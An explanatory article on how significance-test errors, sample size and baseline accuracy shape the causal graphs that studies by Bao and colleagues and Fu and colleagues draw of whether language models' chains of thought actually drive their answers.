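# How errors in significance tests distort causal graphs of AI models

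## Causal graphs of AI models and the tests that decide their edges

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow, or edge, runs from a cause to something it directly affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the 1920s, and above all to the American biologist Sewall Wright. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists have since built a large theory around it. Some researchers now draw causal graphs of AI language models and use significance tests to decide which arrows to include.

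The simplest graphs of this kind have three variables: the instruction a model receives, the chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) and the answer. In an example from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the instruction is to act as a maths teacher and add 625,126 to 542,611, the chain of thought works through the digits from the ones place upwards, and the answer is 1,167,737. A language model writes from left to right, so the graph's arrows can only run forwards, from instruction to chain of thought, from chain of thought to answer, or from instruction straight to answer. Bao and colleagues test the two arrows that end at the answer.

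Two yes-or-no decisions give four possible graphs. The difference between them matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it reached its answer. If no arrow runs from the chain of thought to the answer, the reasoning accompanies the answer without influencing it, so correcting a mistake in the reasoning would not change the answer.

### What an arrow means, and what a missing arrow means

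An arrow from instruction to answer means that changing the instruction can change the answer without going through any other variable in the graph. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao et al., 2025) studies reasoning models, which write a long exploratory "thinking" passage before the tidier chain of thought, so it adds thinking as a fourth variable. An effect that looked direct with three variables may pass through the fourth. The arrow also does not show the size of the effect, which could be one percentage point or seventy.

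Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one. The rule that Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) give epidemiologists in *Causal Diagrams* is to draw an arrow if changing the cause is likely to change the outcome for at least one individual, or if you are unwilling to assume that no such individual exists. Omitting the arrow therefore means assuming that the cause affects nobody. For a language model, the individuals are test questions, so omitting the arrow from chain of thought to answer means assuming that a different chain of thought, under the same instruction, would not have changed the answer to any question. Probably few people who draw these graphs mean anything so strong. They may mean that the average effect is zero, or that the effect is too small to matter, and these claims need different evidence.

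### Two ways to decide an edge

The first way is to intervene, which means setting a variable in a way that overrides its usual causes and changes nothing else directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill. The gas and the igniter normally determine the height of the flame, but someone could pour in kerosene and light it with a match. The gas knob would then no longer affect the flame, but the flame would still affect how the meat cooks. In the causal graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame and keeps the ones that point out of it.

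The equivalent experiment on a language model is to edit its text. The experimenter keeps the instruction, overwrites the chain of thought (with wrong digits, for example), lets the model continue to an answer, and compares the result with an unedited run. This is cleaner than most experiments on people, where a patient either takes the drug or does not. The model can answer the same question with and without the edit, so each question serves as its own control.

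The usual summary of such an experiment is the average treatment effect, the mean change in the outcome that the intervention causes. For the arrow from chain of thought to answer, Bao and colleagues write it as

ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

where Z is the instruction, X the chain of thought and Y the answer, E stands for the mean, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its mean is simply accuracy. A model that scores 80% with its own reasoning and 74% with altered reasoning shows an average treatment effect of −6 percentage points.

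The second way is to observe without intervening. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) describes experiments as the standard way to find causes, but they are often too expensive or unethical, so statisticians have developed ways to learn graphs from associations alone. Suppose the instruction affects the chain of thought, which affects the answer, and there is no direct arrow from instruction to answer. Instruction and answer will then vary together across many runs, but not among runs with the same chain of thought. A conditional independence test checks whether two variables are still associated once others are held fixed. Constraint-based discovery algorithms, such as the classic PC algorithm, run many of these tests. They start with every pair of variables joined and delete an edge whenever a test finds independence.

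Experiments can distinguish three causal graphs that no amount of observational data can: a chain, the same chain reversed, and a common cause in the middle with an arrow to each side. All three imply the same independence. For a language model, the order of the text resolves this ambiguity because later words cannot affect earlier ones. It does not rule out a hidden common cause, such as an answer that is in effect already fixed in the model and shapes both the reasoning and the final line.

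Inferring arrows from associations requires two assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once its direct causes are held fixed. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain only the independencies the graph implies, and none that arise because effects happen to cancel. Experimenters also need a version of faithfulness, because opposite effects can cancel in an average. If altering the chain of thought makes some correct answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers correct, the average treatment effect is zero even though the chain of thought affects the answers.

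### False edges, missing edges and power

The researcher has to decide from a finite number of runs whether to draw an edge. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, nearly always that the effect or association is exactly zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would have been at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. The p-value is a probability of data given a hypothesis, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that "no effect" has a 1% chance of being true. Reading it that way is perhaps the most common mistake in applied statistics.

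The significance level, α, is a cut-off that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. The test rejects the null hypothesis of no effect when the p-value is at or below α. Much of science uses 0.05, but both studies of reasoning above use 0.01. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the edge goes into the graph (or, in constraint-based discovery, stays in). Otherwise it is left out.

| | Edge in the graph | No edge in the graph |
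|---|---|---|
| No real effect | False edge (probability α) | Correct |
| Real effect | Correct (probability = power) | Missing edge (probability 1 − power) |

A false edge (a type I error) is an arrow where there is no effect, and a missing edge (a type II error) is a real effect with no arrow. The significance level, α, is the probability of a false edge that a single test is designed to allow when there is no effect. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size, so it is one minus the probability of a missing edge.

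The researcher chooses α directly, but power depends on α, the amount of data and the size of the effect, which is usually unknown. A test therefore has a different power for each effect size that might be true. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces false edges but, with the same data, increases missing edges.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is the standard choice for comparing right-or-wrong answers to the same questions under two conditions. The test ignores questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times, because they hold no information about a difference between the conditions. It uses only the discordant items, which are the b questions that change from right to wrong under the intervention and the c questions that change from wrong to right. With n questions in all, the average treatment effect is (c − b)/n.

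If the intervention makes no difference to accuracy, a discordant item is as likely to have moved one way as the other. The split between b and c should then look like a run of coin flips. The exact version of the test uses just this fact. It treats b as binomial, with b + c trials and probability one half, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the one in the data. The large-sample version computes

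(b − c)² / (b + c)

and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution this quantity approximately follows when there is no effect and the discordant items are numerous. The test rejects at α = 0.05 if the result exceeds 3.84, and at α = 0.01 if it exceeds 6.63.

Take a model that answers 100 questions, first with its own reasoning and then with altered reasoning.

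| | Right with altered reasoning | Wrong with altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right with own reasoning | 73 | 7 |
| Wrong with own reasoning | 1 | 19 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Here b is 7 and c is 1, so the large-sample statistic is 6²/8 = 4.5, and the p-value is 0.034. In the exact test, the chance of at most one head in eight fair coin flips is 9/256, and doubling it to make the test two-sided gives a p-value of 0.070. At α = 0.05, the same hundred pairs of answers from the same model therefore produce an arrow from chain of thought to answer under the large-sample test but not under the exact test. At α = 0.01, neither test produces the arrow.

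The p-values would be the same for any total number of questions, as long as seven had moved one way and one the other. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, report the same figures for 21 children who had their airways tested before and after a stem cell transplant. With 10,000 questions, the same eight discordant items would change accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and the p-value would still be 0.034.

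The exact test systematically rejects true null hypotheses less often than the large-sample test. Fagerland and colleagues calculated both rejection rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, at a nominal α of 5%. The exact test rejected a true null hypothesis 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. The large-sample test averaged 4.3%, with a maximum of 5.4%. So a researcher who uses the exact test on small samples gets fewer false edges than the nominal α implies, but misses more real ones than with the large-sample test. Detecting a 25-point difference with 80% power took 49 pairs on average with the exact test and 42 with the large-sample test.

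Fagerland and colleagues prefer the mid-p version as a compromise. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.039 for the example above, and its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. They advise against reporting the exact test, and also against a "continuity-corrected" large-sample version with (|b − c| − 1)² in the numerator, which gives 0.077 for the same data. Both are still used for language models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish model, uses the exact test, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected one. The choice of test hardly matters with hundreds of discordant items, but with eight, or even with the 22 in Fagerland and colleagues' second medical example (where different tests give p-values of 0.033 and 0.053), it can determine whether the graph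 includes an edge.

The test also doesn't match what the arrow means. In the example, eight answers changed when the reasoning changed. If the model's output is deterministic, one such change is enough for an arrow under the strict rule that Suzuki and colleagues give, and no test is necessary. McNemar's test checks only whether changes from right to wrong are as common as changes from wrong to right. It doesn't count a wrong answer that changes to a different wrong answer.

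### From single tests to a whole graph

All this threatens an assumption that causal discovery theory calls "correct statistical decisions", which is that every test on finite data gives the same result as it would on unlimited data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists it with the Markov condition and faithfulness among the assumptions that make a learned graph trustworthy. The paper calls it an idealisation that no real test achieves, and arguably the most fragile of these assumptions in practice.

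The graph that these tests produce can depend heavily on the number of questions and the significance level. Suppose that altered reasoning truly turns 7% of questions from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, and that the instruction has no direct effect on the answer. The correct graph then has one arrow into the answer, from the chain of thought. With 100 questions, the large-sample McNemar test has about 60% power to detect this arrow at α = 0.05 and about 28% at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, the two tests together yield the correct graph about 28% of the time, a graph with no arrow into the answer about 71% of the time, and a graph with a false arrow from the instruction about 1% of the time. With 500 questions and the same true effects, power at α = 0.01 rises to nearly 99%, and the tests yield the correct graph about 98% of the time. These graph percentages assume that the two tests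 err independently, which is only roughly right if both compare against the same untouched run.

The model is the same in both cases. A reader who sees only the finished graph cannot tell which case produced it, and a published graph normally rests on a single set of runs. If each test behind a causal graph errs at a known rate, what does the graph look like, and how much of it reflects the model?

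## Graphs of reasoning built from intervention tests

Two studies report enough numbers for a reader to trace how raw accuracies become arrows in graphs of this kind. Bao and colleagues first released theirs as *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners* (2024), then published it under a new title at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025. Fu and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, extended the work to reasoning models in September 2025.

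The 2024 study covers four models that are now outdated: the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Both studies label these same models but use different rules, so comparing the studies shows how much of a causal graph can change while the model stays the same.

### The experiments

Bao and colleagues use six tasks. Three are mathematical, with 500 questions each: adding six-digit numbers, multiplying three-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The other three test logic: ProofWriter (600 questions), FOLIO (204), and LogiQA (600).

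For the baseline, the experimenters put the model's own chain of thought back into the prompt and ask for the answer. This step alone can change accuracy. GPT-3.5 gets 67.4% of the addition problems right when it writes the chain of thought and the answer in one go, but 78.2% in the baseline run. This 10.8-point gap is larger than several of the effects that are later drawn as arrows in the graph.

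They then either replace the chain of thought with a correct ("golden") one from the dataset, which should help, or corrupt the model's own text, which should hurt. To corrupt it, they replace the numbers with random digits in the maths tasks and negate the last third of the statements in the logic tasks. They chose the last third after finding that negating the beginning or the middle made no significant difference. They also tried reordering the steps and mixing up names, but the model usually ignored the altered text and started a new line of reasoning. Choosing an edit because it works is reasonable for showing that an arrow exists, since one effective edit is enough, but the size of its effect is then little guide to the effect of edits in general.

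The experimenters also intervene on the instruction in two ways. In one, GPT-4 rewrites the prompt so that the model has to play a detective, a chef or a judge instead of a maths teacher. In the other, the experimenters add a wrong hint, "I think the correct answer is", followed by a corrupted answer. They run both interventions once with the model's own chain of thought held fixed and once with the correct one held fixed. Neither intervention changes the question, so an arrow from instruction to answer means that wording or hints affect the answer. A graph without that arrow does not show whether the answer depends directly on the question.

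Each intervention gets a McNemar's test at α = 0.01. The published tables imply that one significant result, in either direction, is enough to draw an arrow. The arrow from chain of thought to answer depends on up to two tests and the arrow from instruction to answer on up to four, and each test adds another chance of a false arrow. FOLIO and LogiQA lack correct chains of thought, so these arrows depend on only one and two tests there, respectively.

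The authors attach a meaning to each of the four shapes that the two arrows can form.

| Shape | Chain of thought → answer | Instruction → answer | What the authors take it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons: it derives the answer from the text |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The model explains: the text justifies an answer it already favours |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
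| Isolation | No | No | The model recalls a memorised answer (the 2025 reading) |

Both teams treat the causal chain as the ideal.

### GPT-3.5 on word problems and on addition

GPT-3.5 gets opposite labels on two of the maths tasks. The table shows its baseline accuracy and the percentage-point change under each intervention. An asterisk marks p < 0.01.

| | GSM8K | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy, own chain of thought | 74.2% | 78.2% |
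| Correct chain of thought | +25.8* | −1.4 |
| Corrupted chain of thought | −72.4* | −1.8 |
| Different role | 0.0 | −12.6* |
| Wrong hint | +0.4 | −55.4* |
| Accuracy with correct chain of thought | 100.0% | 76.8% |
| Different role, correct chain of thought | 0.0 | −14.2* |
| Wrong hint, correct chain of thought | 0.0 | −57.0* |
| Label | Causal chain | Common cause |

On GSM8K the tests hardly seem necessary. The model answers all 500 questions correctly when given a correct chain of thought. All 129 discordant items therefore moved from wrong to right, and the large-sample McNemar statistic is 129, against a cut-off of 6.63. With corrupted numbers in the chain of thought, the model answers nine of the 500 questions correctly. Roles and hints have no measurable effect. The graph therefore has one arrow, from chain of thought to answer, which makes it the causal chain.

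The pattern reverses on addition. Both edits to the chain of thought change accuracy by less than two points, while a wrong hint makes the model answer 277 fewer questions correctly. The graph has only one arrow, from instruction to answer.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 adds six-digit numbers correctly 96.2% of the time when it answers directly. When it writes out the steps, 97.4% of its chains of thought contain a mistake, and in 64.8% of all cases a faulty chain precedes a correct answer. Corrupting the chain therefore mostly replaces one wrong chain with another, so the tiny effect is weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the steps. Supplying a correct chain is a better test, and that doesn't improve accuracy either. The model apparently computes the sum without relying on the steps it writes, unless someone suggests a different sum.

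The arrow on GSM8K is harder to interpret than its size suggests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, worked solutions to 300 GSM8K questions and corrupted the final third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 points. Garcia then removed only the closing line, "The answer is X", and repeated the corruption. This time accuracy fell by 4 points, from 96% to 92% (p = 0.022). At α = 0.01, the test would have produced an arrow with the closing line but not without it, although the reasoning steps were identical.

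So a large part of such an effect may come from the model copying a stated answer. GPT-3.5's scores of 100% with correct text and 1.8% with scrambled numbers are consistent with copying. An arrow from the text to the answer would still be correct, since the text does affect the answer, but reading it as "the model derives its answer from the steps" would claim too much. Garcia also found that larger models followed a wrong closing line less often. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters did so in 63% to 100% of cases, and one with 32 billion did so in about 1%.

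### The 2024 labels and the authors' caveats

Bao and colleagues build 24 graphs, one for each of four models on each of six tasks. Ten graphs show full connection, five show common cause, five show isolation and four show the causal chain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have two causal chains each, and the Llama models have none. Because the GPT models still often fall under common cause or isolation, Bao and colleagues conclude that making a model larger does not by itself bring it nearer to the ideal shape. They also find no direct link between shape and accuracy. GPT-4 has no more causal chains than GPT-3.5, although its average accuracy is 41% higher in relative terms.

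In a note to their overview of the labels, they describe the classification as "not strictly defined but statistically significant". They also point out that the non-significant effects are not zero, and infer that every model on every task probably does some mixture of reasoning and explaining. In GPT-3.5's results, for example, a wrong hint on ProofWriter lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, about ten questions out of 600, and the graph gets an arrow. The same kind of hint has a larger measured effect on FOLIO, 2.5 points or five questions out of 204, but the graph gets no arrow there and the label is therefore "causal chain".

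If the labels capture something real, they should predict behaviour outside the tests that produced them. Bao and colleagues looked for this in consistency errors, where a correct chain of thought precedes a wrong answer or a faulty one precedes a right answer. They checked 200 answers per task by hand for GSM8K and the logic tasks, and compared the arithmetic steps with reference solutions.

| Label (2024) | Consistency errors |
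|---|---|
| Causal chain | GPT-3.5: GSM8K 0%, FOLIO 12.5%. GPT-4: GSM8K 0%, Multiplication 17.8% |
| Full connection | GPT-3.5: LogiQA 12.5%, ProofWriter 28.0%, Multiplication 44.4%. GPT-4: ProofWriter 6.0% |
| Common cause | GPT-3.5: Addition 64.8%. GPT-4: Addition 74.4% |
| Isolation | GPT-4: FOLIO 7.0%, LogiQA 1.0% |

The paper reports the fewest errors for causal chains and the most for common causes, as its authors expected. On average, this holds for the first three rows. But the common-cause row covers only one task, addition, measured on two models, so the effect of the graph's shape is hard to separate from the effect of the task. The comparison also leaves out isolation, where the chain of thought is supposed to have no influence on the answer. The two should therefore disagree fairly often, but they disagree less often than in the causal chains. A model can produce both good text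 and good answers without one causing the other, but if that explains the low rate of disagreement, a low error rate is poor evidence of a causal connection in the other rows too.

### The extension to reasoning models

Fu and colleagues keep McNemar's test and the 0.01 level, and simplify the rest. They corrupt the chain of thought, corrupt the separate thinking passage if the model has one, and add a wrong hint. They no longer supply correct chains of thought or change the role. They also set every gain in accuracy to zero, because all their interventions are meant to lower accuracy. For a reasoning model, they count a significant effect of either the thinking passage or the chain of thought as an arrow from reasoning to answer, which lets them reuse the four shapes.

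The worked example is the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication. Its accuracy is 99.0% without intervention, 98.8% with corrupted thinking, 65.2% with a corrupted chain of thought and 98.2% with a wrong hint. Only the corrupted chain of thought has a significant effect, so the label is causal chain. DeepSeek-R1 gets this label on five of its six tasks. The exception is addition, where a wrong hint lowers accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%, a drop of nine questions out of 500 that changes the label to full connection.

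The headline comparison covers five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, with six tasks each.

| Label (2025) | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 9 of 30 (30%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Common cause | 6 (20%) | 1 (3%) |
| Full connection | 7 (23%) | 9 (30%) |
| Isolation | 8 (27%) | 1 (3%) |

The 30% and 63% figures may not be comparable, because the newer models also face a different set of word problems. Within the table, the average for reasoning models combines two groups with different results. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B have five causal chains each. Three smaller models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, have three each, as does Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model. Fu and colleagues conclude that training by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check matters more than writing a long thinking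 passage.

The paper tests this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. The model had one causal chain out of six before training and four after 2,000 steps. All three new causal chains appeared because the arrow from instruction to answer disappeared. On ProofWriter, the wrong hint caused 11.2% of the largest possible drop in accuracy before training and 1.5% afterwards, which is a substantial change. On LogiQA, the figure fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but the arrow still disappeared. In a parallel run that began from the untuned base model, the number of causal chains went from zero to one, back to zero, and then to two. The paper presents the training runs as a steady improvement in causal structure, and the effect of hints did shrink in several tasks, but the number of causal chains is an erratic measure of that improvement.

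### The same models under two rules

Both studies label GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Llama 2 models on the same six tasks. Seven of the 24 labels differ.

| Model and task | 2024 label | 2025 label | Significant effects behind the lost arrows (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | Causal chain | Isolation | Correct chain of thought: +5.2 |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain | Wrong hint with correct chain of thought: −6.0 |
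| Llama-2-70B, Addition | Full connection | Causal chain | Wrong hint with correct chain of thought: −30.4 |
| Llama-2-70B, Multiplication | Full connection | Isolation | Correct chain of thought: +18.0. With it in place, different role: −9.6, wrong hint: −5.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Full connection | Isolation | Correct chain of thought: +35.6. With it in place, different role: −4.8, wrong hint: −22.4 |
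| Llama-2-70B, ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain | Wrong hint with correct chain of thought: −20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, ProofWriter | Full connection | Common cause | Correct chain of thought: +13.8 |

The models probably didn't change. GPT-4's accuracy under corrupted text and under wrong hints matches to three decimal places between the two papers on all six tasks, so these look like the same runs with new labels.

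All seven changes only remove arrows. The 2024 graphs of these four models have 29 arrows into the answer, and the 2025 graphs have 20. Four of the nine lost arrows ran from chain of thought to answer and rested on tests that supplied the correct chain of thought, which the later study no longer does. The other five ran from instruction to answer and rested on tests that held the correct chain of thought fixed. Those tests had found harm, in one case on 152 of 500 questions. Dropping helpful interventions therefore explains only part of the relabelling. Fu and colleagues also stopped testing hints and roles with the correct chain of thought held fixed, the condition in which they had done much of their damage.

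From the 2024 labels to the 2025 labels, full connection falls from ten graphs to four, isolation rises from five to eight, and causal chains rise from four to six. Llama-2-70B goes from no causal chains to two, level with GPT-4. Isolation, in which nothing tested affects the answer, is the most common shape for the four models under the 2025 labels, whereas "most models mix reasoning and explaining" was a fair summary of the 2024 labels.

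Applying the new rule to the asterisks in the 2024 tables reproduces 23 of the 24 new labels. The exception is GPT-3.5 on multiplication, where a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Only the 2025 table marks this drop as significant. Without that mark, the new rule would have produced a causal chain instead of full connection. The accuracies alone don't show which table is right. A drop of 4.2 points is a net loss of 21 correct answers, and the large-sample McNemar statistic exceeds 6.63 only if at most 65 answers in total changed between right and wrong. Neither paper reports how many did.

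It is reasonable to guess that the 2024 table is wrong here, because it has at least one other error. When the experimenters corrupted the chain of thought of one version of Mistral-7B, another open model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. That drop would be significant at 0.01 under any version of the test, and the 2025 paper reports it as significant, but the 2024 table lacks the asterisk that marks significance. Conversely, for the base version of Mistral-7B on FOLIO, the 2024 paper reports a drop of 10.3 points under a wrong hint as significant, while the 2025 paper reports it as non-significant, and the label changes from common cause to isolation.

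Both papers also label three versions of Mistral-7B, and GPT-3.5 with two, four or eight worked examples in the prompt. Of these 36 labels, 14 changed. With four examples, a wrong hint significantly raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiplication, from 67.2% to 73.0%. The gain was unexpected, but an arrow means only that the hint changes the answers, and it did. The 2025 graph omits this arrow, which is in the 2024 graph, because gains were set to zero, so the label changed from full connection to causal chain. The same thing happened with two and with eight examples.

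This affects one of the later paper's conclusions, that examples in the prompt slightly improve the causal structure. With zero, two, four and eight examples, GPT-3.5 has two, three, two and three causal chains by the 2025 labels, but two, two, one and two by the 2024 labels. Both papers also support the claim with the average strength of the effects, which doesn't depend on the number of chains.

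### What a lost arrow can hide

GPT-4 on GSM8K is the hardest relabelling to accept. Corrupting the chain of thought lowered its accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.2%, so the later rule yields isolation, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised answers. But the 2024 paper also reports that GPT-4 scores 49.6% on GSM8K without writing any reasoning, against 94.6% with a chain of thought. A model that had memorised the answers wouldn't lose almost half of them, although the comparison isn't a clean intervention because the prompt for direct answers differs too. More likely, GPT-4 detected the scrambled numbers and worked around them, as a careful human reader would.

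*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two tests. Cutting the chain of thought short tests whether the model needs it, while injecting errors tests whether a wrong chain of thought still constrains what the model writes next. GPT-4 seems to have needed its reasoning on GSM8K but not to have followed mistakes in it. The 2025 rule tests only for constraint, so it gives the same label to a model that catches errors and a model that ignores its own reasoning.

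Newer work also finds that helpful and harmful edits differ in how strongly they affect a model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which has models fill in a structured intermediate step before they answer, finds that wrong edits generally disrupt a model more easily than right edits correct it. Llama-2-70B shows the opposite on GSM8K, where a correct chain of thought added 35.6 points and a corrupted one took away 3.2, a drop that was not statistically significant. A study that tests only one kind of edit can therefore miss an arrow that the other kind would reveal.

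No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the labelling on models from 2026, but the graph is still in use. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train models with the causal chain as the target. They also block the model from attending to the instruction while it writes its answer, which closes the most direct route from instruction to answer. Some information about the instruction can still reach the answer through the model's internal states for the chain of thought, because those states formed while the model could see the instruction.

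Wang and colleagues measure the result by effect sizes instead of sorting models into the four shapes. For one measure, they keep the chain of thought fixed, swap in a different question, and check whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends directly on the question, which the role changes and wrong hints could not test.

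## How sample size and baseline accuracy decide which edges appear

A test can produce an arrow only if enough answers change. When all the changes are from right to wrong, the exact McNemar test at α = 0.01 requires at least eight, because seven give a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016, and eight give 2/256, or 0.008. The large-sample test requires only seven. The exact test's minimum rises if any answers change from wrong to right. With one such change, ten changes from right to wrong are not enough (p = 0.012), but eleven are (p = 0.006). Neither of the two studies of reasoning reports which version of the test it used.

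Eight questions make up a much larger share of a small task than of a large one. The table gives our own calculations for the task sizes in those studies.

| Task | Questions | Smallest change that can be significant | Change that is significant 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 204 | 3.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Addition, Multiplication, GSM8K | 500 | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| ProofWriter, LogiQA | 600 | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |

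The third column shows the best case, in which eight answers change, all in the same direction. The last column shows the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test finds with a chosen power, here 80%. It depends on how many answers change in total, and the figures assume that one in ten do.

The published results show the consequences. In each pair of rows below, the larger effect is the one that failed the test.

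| Model, task and intervention | Questions | Change (points) | Net answers lost | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO, wrong hint | 204 | −2.5 | 5 | No |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter, wrong hint | 600 | −1.7 | 10 | Yes |
| Llama-2-70B, FOLIO, corrupted chain of thought | 204 | −4.4 | 9 | No |
| Llama-2-70B, ProofWriter, corrupted chain of thought | 600 | −2.5 | 15 | Yes |
| GPT-4, FOLIO, corrupted chain of thought | 204 | −4.9 | 10 | No |
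| DeepSeek-R1, Addition, wrong hint | 500 | −1.8 | 9 | Yes |

A drop of 2.5 points on FOLIO cannot be significant at the 0.01 level. It is a net loss of five answers, and the p-value is lowest when no answer improved. Even then, it is 0.063 in the exact test and 0.025 in the large-sample test.

In the last pair, GPT-4 lost more answers than DeepSeek-R1 and still got no arrow. At least two of GPT-4's wrong answers must have become right if the researchers used the exact test, and at least three if they used the large-sample one. DeepSeek-R1 had only two wrong answers out of 500, so at most two corrections could offset its losses. The size of the task still matters. If FOLIO had 500 questions and answers changed in the same proportions, GPT-4's drop would be significant in the large-sample test as long as no more than about 18% of its answers changed.

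If small tasks lose arrows, FOLIO should rarely show full connection, which requires both arrows. Outside their training runs, Fu and colleagues label 13 models, counting three versions of Mistral-7B. None of the 13 shows full connection on FOLIO, whereas 20 of the 65 graphs for the other tasks do. Both arrows can appear on FOLIO when the effects are large. With two, four or eight worked examples in the prompt, a wrong hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on FOLIO by 9 to 15 points, and the graph shows full connection each time. Thirteen graphs is a small sample, and FOLIO differs from the other tasks in more than size. But the absence of an arrow from instruction to answer is one of the two conditions for a causal chain, so a small test set can make a model look closer to that ideal.

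### Floors and ceilings

To detect a harmful intervention, the test also needs a model that gets enough answers right without it, because the harm can only show up as right answers turning wrong. In Bao and colleagues' tables, Llama-2-7B gets one of 500 multiplication problems right, and the version of Mistral-7B trained on human preferences gets five. Even if a corrupted chain of thought made all five answers wrong, the result would not be significant at 0.01 in either version of the test.

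The 2025 rule uses only harmful interventions, so both models were certain to get the label "isolation" on this task. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as a sign of memorised answers, but a model that gets one product in 500 right has clearly not memorised the products. Only the 2024 study supplied correct chains of thought. These raised the Mistral model from five right answers to 29, a significant gain, and its label was then "causal chain".

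The same 13 models have 15 isolation labels. By our count, four of these labels belong to models that had five or fewer correct answers to lose. A fifth belongs to Llama-2-70B on Multiplication, which had eight, so a drop would have been significant under the exact test only if the model lost all eight and gained none.

Because baseline accuracy limits the size of an effect, Fu and colleagues also report a relative effect, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the largest drop possible. A model that falls from 90% to zero and one that falls from 70% to zero both have a relative effect of 100%. This makes effect sizes easier to compare across models but does not change the significance test. On Addition, a wrong hint removed every right answer from both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so both have a relative effect of 100%. Only the instruction-tuned version gets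 an arrow, because it had 15 right answers and the base version had one.

Multiple-choice tasks have a higher accuracy floor because a model can get some answers right by guessing. ProofWriter offers three options, so guessing yields about 33%. The preference-trained Mistral model scores 31% there, and corrupting its chain of thought changes its accuracy by 0.0 points, as expected if it was guessing. GPT-3.5 falls from 52.0% to 42.7% on the same task when its chain of thought is corrupted. The drop is 17.9% of its original accuracy, but about 50% of the gap between that accuracy and chance. Unlike a corrupted chain of thought, a wrong hint points to a particular wrong option, so it can push accuracy well below chance. Llama-2-7B drops from 40.0% to 11.7% when given one.

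High baseline accuracy can also hide the effect of a helpful intervention. GPT-4 adds six-digit numbers with 100% accuracy in the baseline run, so a correct chain of thought cannot improve on it. On a task with 500 questions, the exact test can detect an improvement only if the model gets at least eight answers wrong at baseline, an accuracy of 98.4% or less.

For harmful interventions, however, a high baseline makes the test more sensitive, because there are many right answers to lose and few wrong ones that could become right and offset the losses. This matters for the 2025 comparison between ordinary and reasoning models, because the reasoning models are generally more accurate. The arrow from reasoning to answer appears in 28 of the reasoning models' 30 graphs and 16 of the ordinary models' 30. Floor effects account for only two of the 14 arrows missing from the ordinary models' graphs,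 those for the Llama models on Multiplication. The effects also differ in size. Corrupting the chain of thought lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on FOLIO by 16.2 points, more than three times the drop for GPT-4.

### Calculating power

For paired right-or-wrong answers, power depends on two rates as well as on the number of questions. Let p be the share of questions that the intervention turns from right to wrong, and q the share that it turns from wrong to right. With n questions, the power of the large-sample McNemar test is approximately

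power ≈ Φ( (|p − q| √n − z √(p + q)) / √(p + q − (p − q)²) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 2.58 for α = 0.01 or 1.96 for α = 0.05. The first term in the numerator is the effect, which is weighted more heavily as n grows. The second is the test's threshold, which rises when more answers change in either direction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a slightly simpler version of the formula with almost the same results.

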